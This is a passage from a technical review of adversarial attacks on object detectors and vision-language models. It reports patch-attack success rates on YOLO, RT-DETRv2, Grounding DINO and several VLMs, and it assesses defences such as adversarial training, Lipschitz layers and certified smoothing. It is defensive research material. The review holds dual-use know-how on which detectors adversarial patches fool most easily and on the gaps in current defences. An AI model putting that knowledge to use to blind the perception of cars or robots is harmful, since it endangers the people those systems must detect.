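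The attacker had each model's weights. The patch covered the middle of a person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. Training the patch lowered the highest "person" confidence in ordinary detectors and, in open-vocabulary detectors, the highest similarity between any image region and the word "person".

As a control, Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch. An attack succeeded if no box overlapped the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. These are the results for the detectors, first on photos like those used in training and then on street scenes from Waymo's cars:

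| Detector | Type | Success rate, similar photos | Success rate, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed classes | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | Fixed classes | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed classes, transformer | 61.9% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| Grounding DINO, Base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 40.2% |

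Grounding DINO resisted EBAD's transferred perturbations, but a patch trained on its own weights fools it about as often as it fools RT-DETRv2. Its good results in the survey therefore reflect the choice of surrogates more than its robustness to an attacker with access to its weights.

YOLO-World did much better, but the tests don't show why. Liang and colleagues trained one patch per model with one kind of loss, and another loss might work better on YOLO-World. They also used a confidence threshold of 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors such as YOLO-World and 0.5 for the others, so a patch had to lower YOLO-World's confidence further to make a box disappear.

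The five vision-language models failed on 9.2% to 57.7% of similar photos. The two most vulnerable, InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B, begin each box with a special marker, and the patch can suppress that marker. The other three write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always return a box, though it may be in the wrong place. But their resistance can depend on the wording of the request. The same patch fooled MiniCPM-V 4.6 on 9.2% of images when it was asked to "locate" the person and on 42.7% when a similar request used "identify".

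The detectors failed in different ways, which matters for any system that uses their boxes. YOLO11s usually detected no one. On street scenes, Grounding DINO Tiny more often put the box in the wrong place, and in 16.6% of cases it put it on the patch. A robot could treat a misplaced box as a correct detection.

All of these tests were digital and white-box. Liang and colleagues printed no patches and didn't test whether a patch trained on one model fools another.

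### What adversarial training optimises

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the detector during training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. *LipSSD* gives the standard objective, where θ stands for the detector's weights:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L( x + δ, y; θ ) ]

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed image with its true labels. If the developer uses ten PGD rounds, each training step takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

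A detector's loss has several terms, so the developer also has to choose which one to attack. A method from 2019 called MTD uses PGD on the class loss and on the box loss. The *LipSSD* researchers applied it to SSD and then tested the detector on VOC, including with attacks it had not seen in training. These are the mAP values at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Version of SSD | No attack | PGD on class loss | PGD on box loss | DAG | TOG vanishing | TOG mislabelling |
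|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MTD, with batch normalisation | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 11.1 | 21.9 | 30.3 |
| MTD, without it | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| MTD plus Lipschitz layers | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

(Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales a network's internal values during training.)

Adversarial training lowered SSD's score on clean images by 14.6 points in the better version and 32.1 in the other. But the better version still scored 15 to 38 points under attacks that reduced the standard detector's score to less than 2.

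The perturbations were small, however. The tests limited their overall length (ℓ2 norm) to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SSD's images have 270,000 values, so this allows a typical change of 5 / √270,000 = 0.0096 per value, or about 2.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation that changes every value by 10, the smallest budget in EBAD's main tests, would be about four times as long. The results don't show how much accuracy the detectors would keep against a perturbation of that size.

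Lipschitz layers limit how fast a network's output can change:

‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

If K is 1, a perturbation of length 5 can move the output by at most 5. The combined version in the table did slightly worse than plain MTD on the two attacks used in training but better on the unseen ones. On KITTI, a Lipschitz version without adversarial training lost only 3 points on clean images and scored 65.3 points under PGD on the class loss, compared with 22.9 for standard SSD. But the KITTI images were much larger and the perturbation limit was 1, so the typical change was about 0.14 per pixel value.

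Other methods also improve robustness. According to *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), adversarial training works better if the backbone has already been adversarially trained. On COCO at a budget of 4, this gave FCOS another 7.5 points under attack. RobustDet adjusts its weights depending on whether an image looks clean or adversarial. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that RobustDet beats MTD on both kinds of image, but that its mAP is still at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

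### Training against patches and objects

A detector that has learned to ignore faint perturbations may still be vulnerable to a visible pattern. *SABER* (2025) tested this with BEVDet, which locates objects in three dimensions from a car's camera images. The researchers replaced 10% of the training data with PGD examples at a perturbation budget of 8 and trained the detector for two more passes. When they placed an adversarial 3D object, which they had computed on the original BEVDet, in the scenes, the retrained detector's accuracy still fell substantially.

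This is a transfer attack on a defended detector, but it is a weak test of the defence because the retraining was short and used whole-image perturbations instead of adversarial objects.

Developers can also train detectors on adversarial patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists scores of 47% for Meta Adversarial Training on small traffic lights and 92.2% for Adversarial Pixel Masking, which hides suspicious pixels, on the INRIA pedestrian photos. The tasks are too different for these scores to show which defence is better.

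### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can cause a specified kind of error.

One defence is median smoothing, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Chiang and colleagues (2020). It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each, and reports the median of each box coordinate. A small perturbation can shift the distribution of these results only by a limited amount. If the perturbation's length is at most half the standard deviation of the noise, the median under attack stays between about the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original results. For example, if those percentiles put the left edge of a box at pixels 196 and 205, the attack cannot move the reported edge outside that range. With a finite number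 of copies, this guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. If the results vary widely, the range may be too wide to be useful.

DetectorGuard protects against patches that hide objects. It uses a separate classifier to estimate where objects are and raises an alarm if the detector has no box for one of them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, it has a proof that covers any patch-hiding attack within the stated limits, and it lowers performance on clean images by less than 1%. But the proof applies only to objects that meet the conditions for a certificate, and it doesn't cover mislabelling.

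*LipSSD* describes certified defences for detectors as still at an early stage. NMS and the box coordinates make robustness proofs harder for detectors than for classifiers. LipSSD itself has no certificate, partly because the part that predicts boxes is unconstrained.

### Attacks that nobody seems to have tested

No one appears to have published a test of an ensemble, context-aware or generator attack on an adversarially trained detector. Researchers have tested context-aware attacks against context checks, and a service can watch for repeated queries, but neither defence changes how the detector responds to a perturbation.

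A detector that withstands strong white-box attacks should also withstand EBAD or GAMA. An attacker with the weights could always submit the image that a transfer attack produces, so the strongest possible white-box attack does at least as much damage within the same budget. The existing tests can't confirm that a detector would withstand EBAD, because EBAD's budget allows much larger changes and its goal is to relabel one object.

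Tests on newer detectors without such training are also scarce:

| Kind of attack | Newest detectors with reported results |
|---|---|
| Ensemble (EBAD) | RTMDet, GLIP, Grounding DINO |
| Context-aware | DETR |
| Generator (UEA) | DINO |

The ensemble results include only the drop in mAP, not EBAD's success rate. None of the three kinds of attack seems to have published results on YOLO11, YOLO26 or RT-DETRv2.

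*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) introduces a tool suitable for such tests, which supports almost all prominent detector designs and three datasets. The tool builds on MMDetection, which Cai and colleagues also used. The paper describes three attacks, FGSM, PGD and a close relative of PGD, all of which use the victim detector's gradients.
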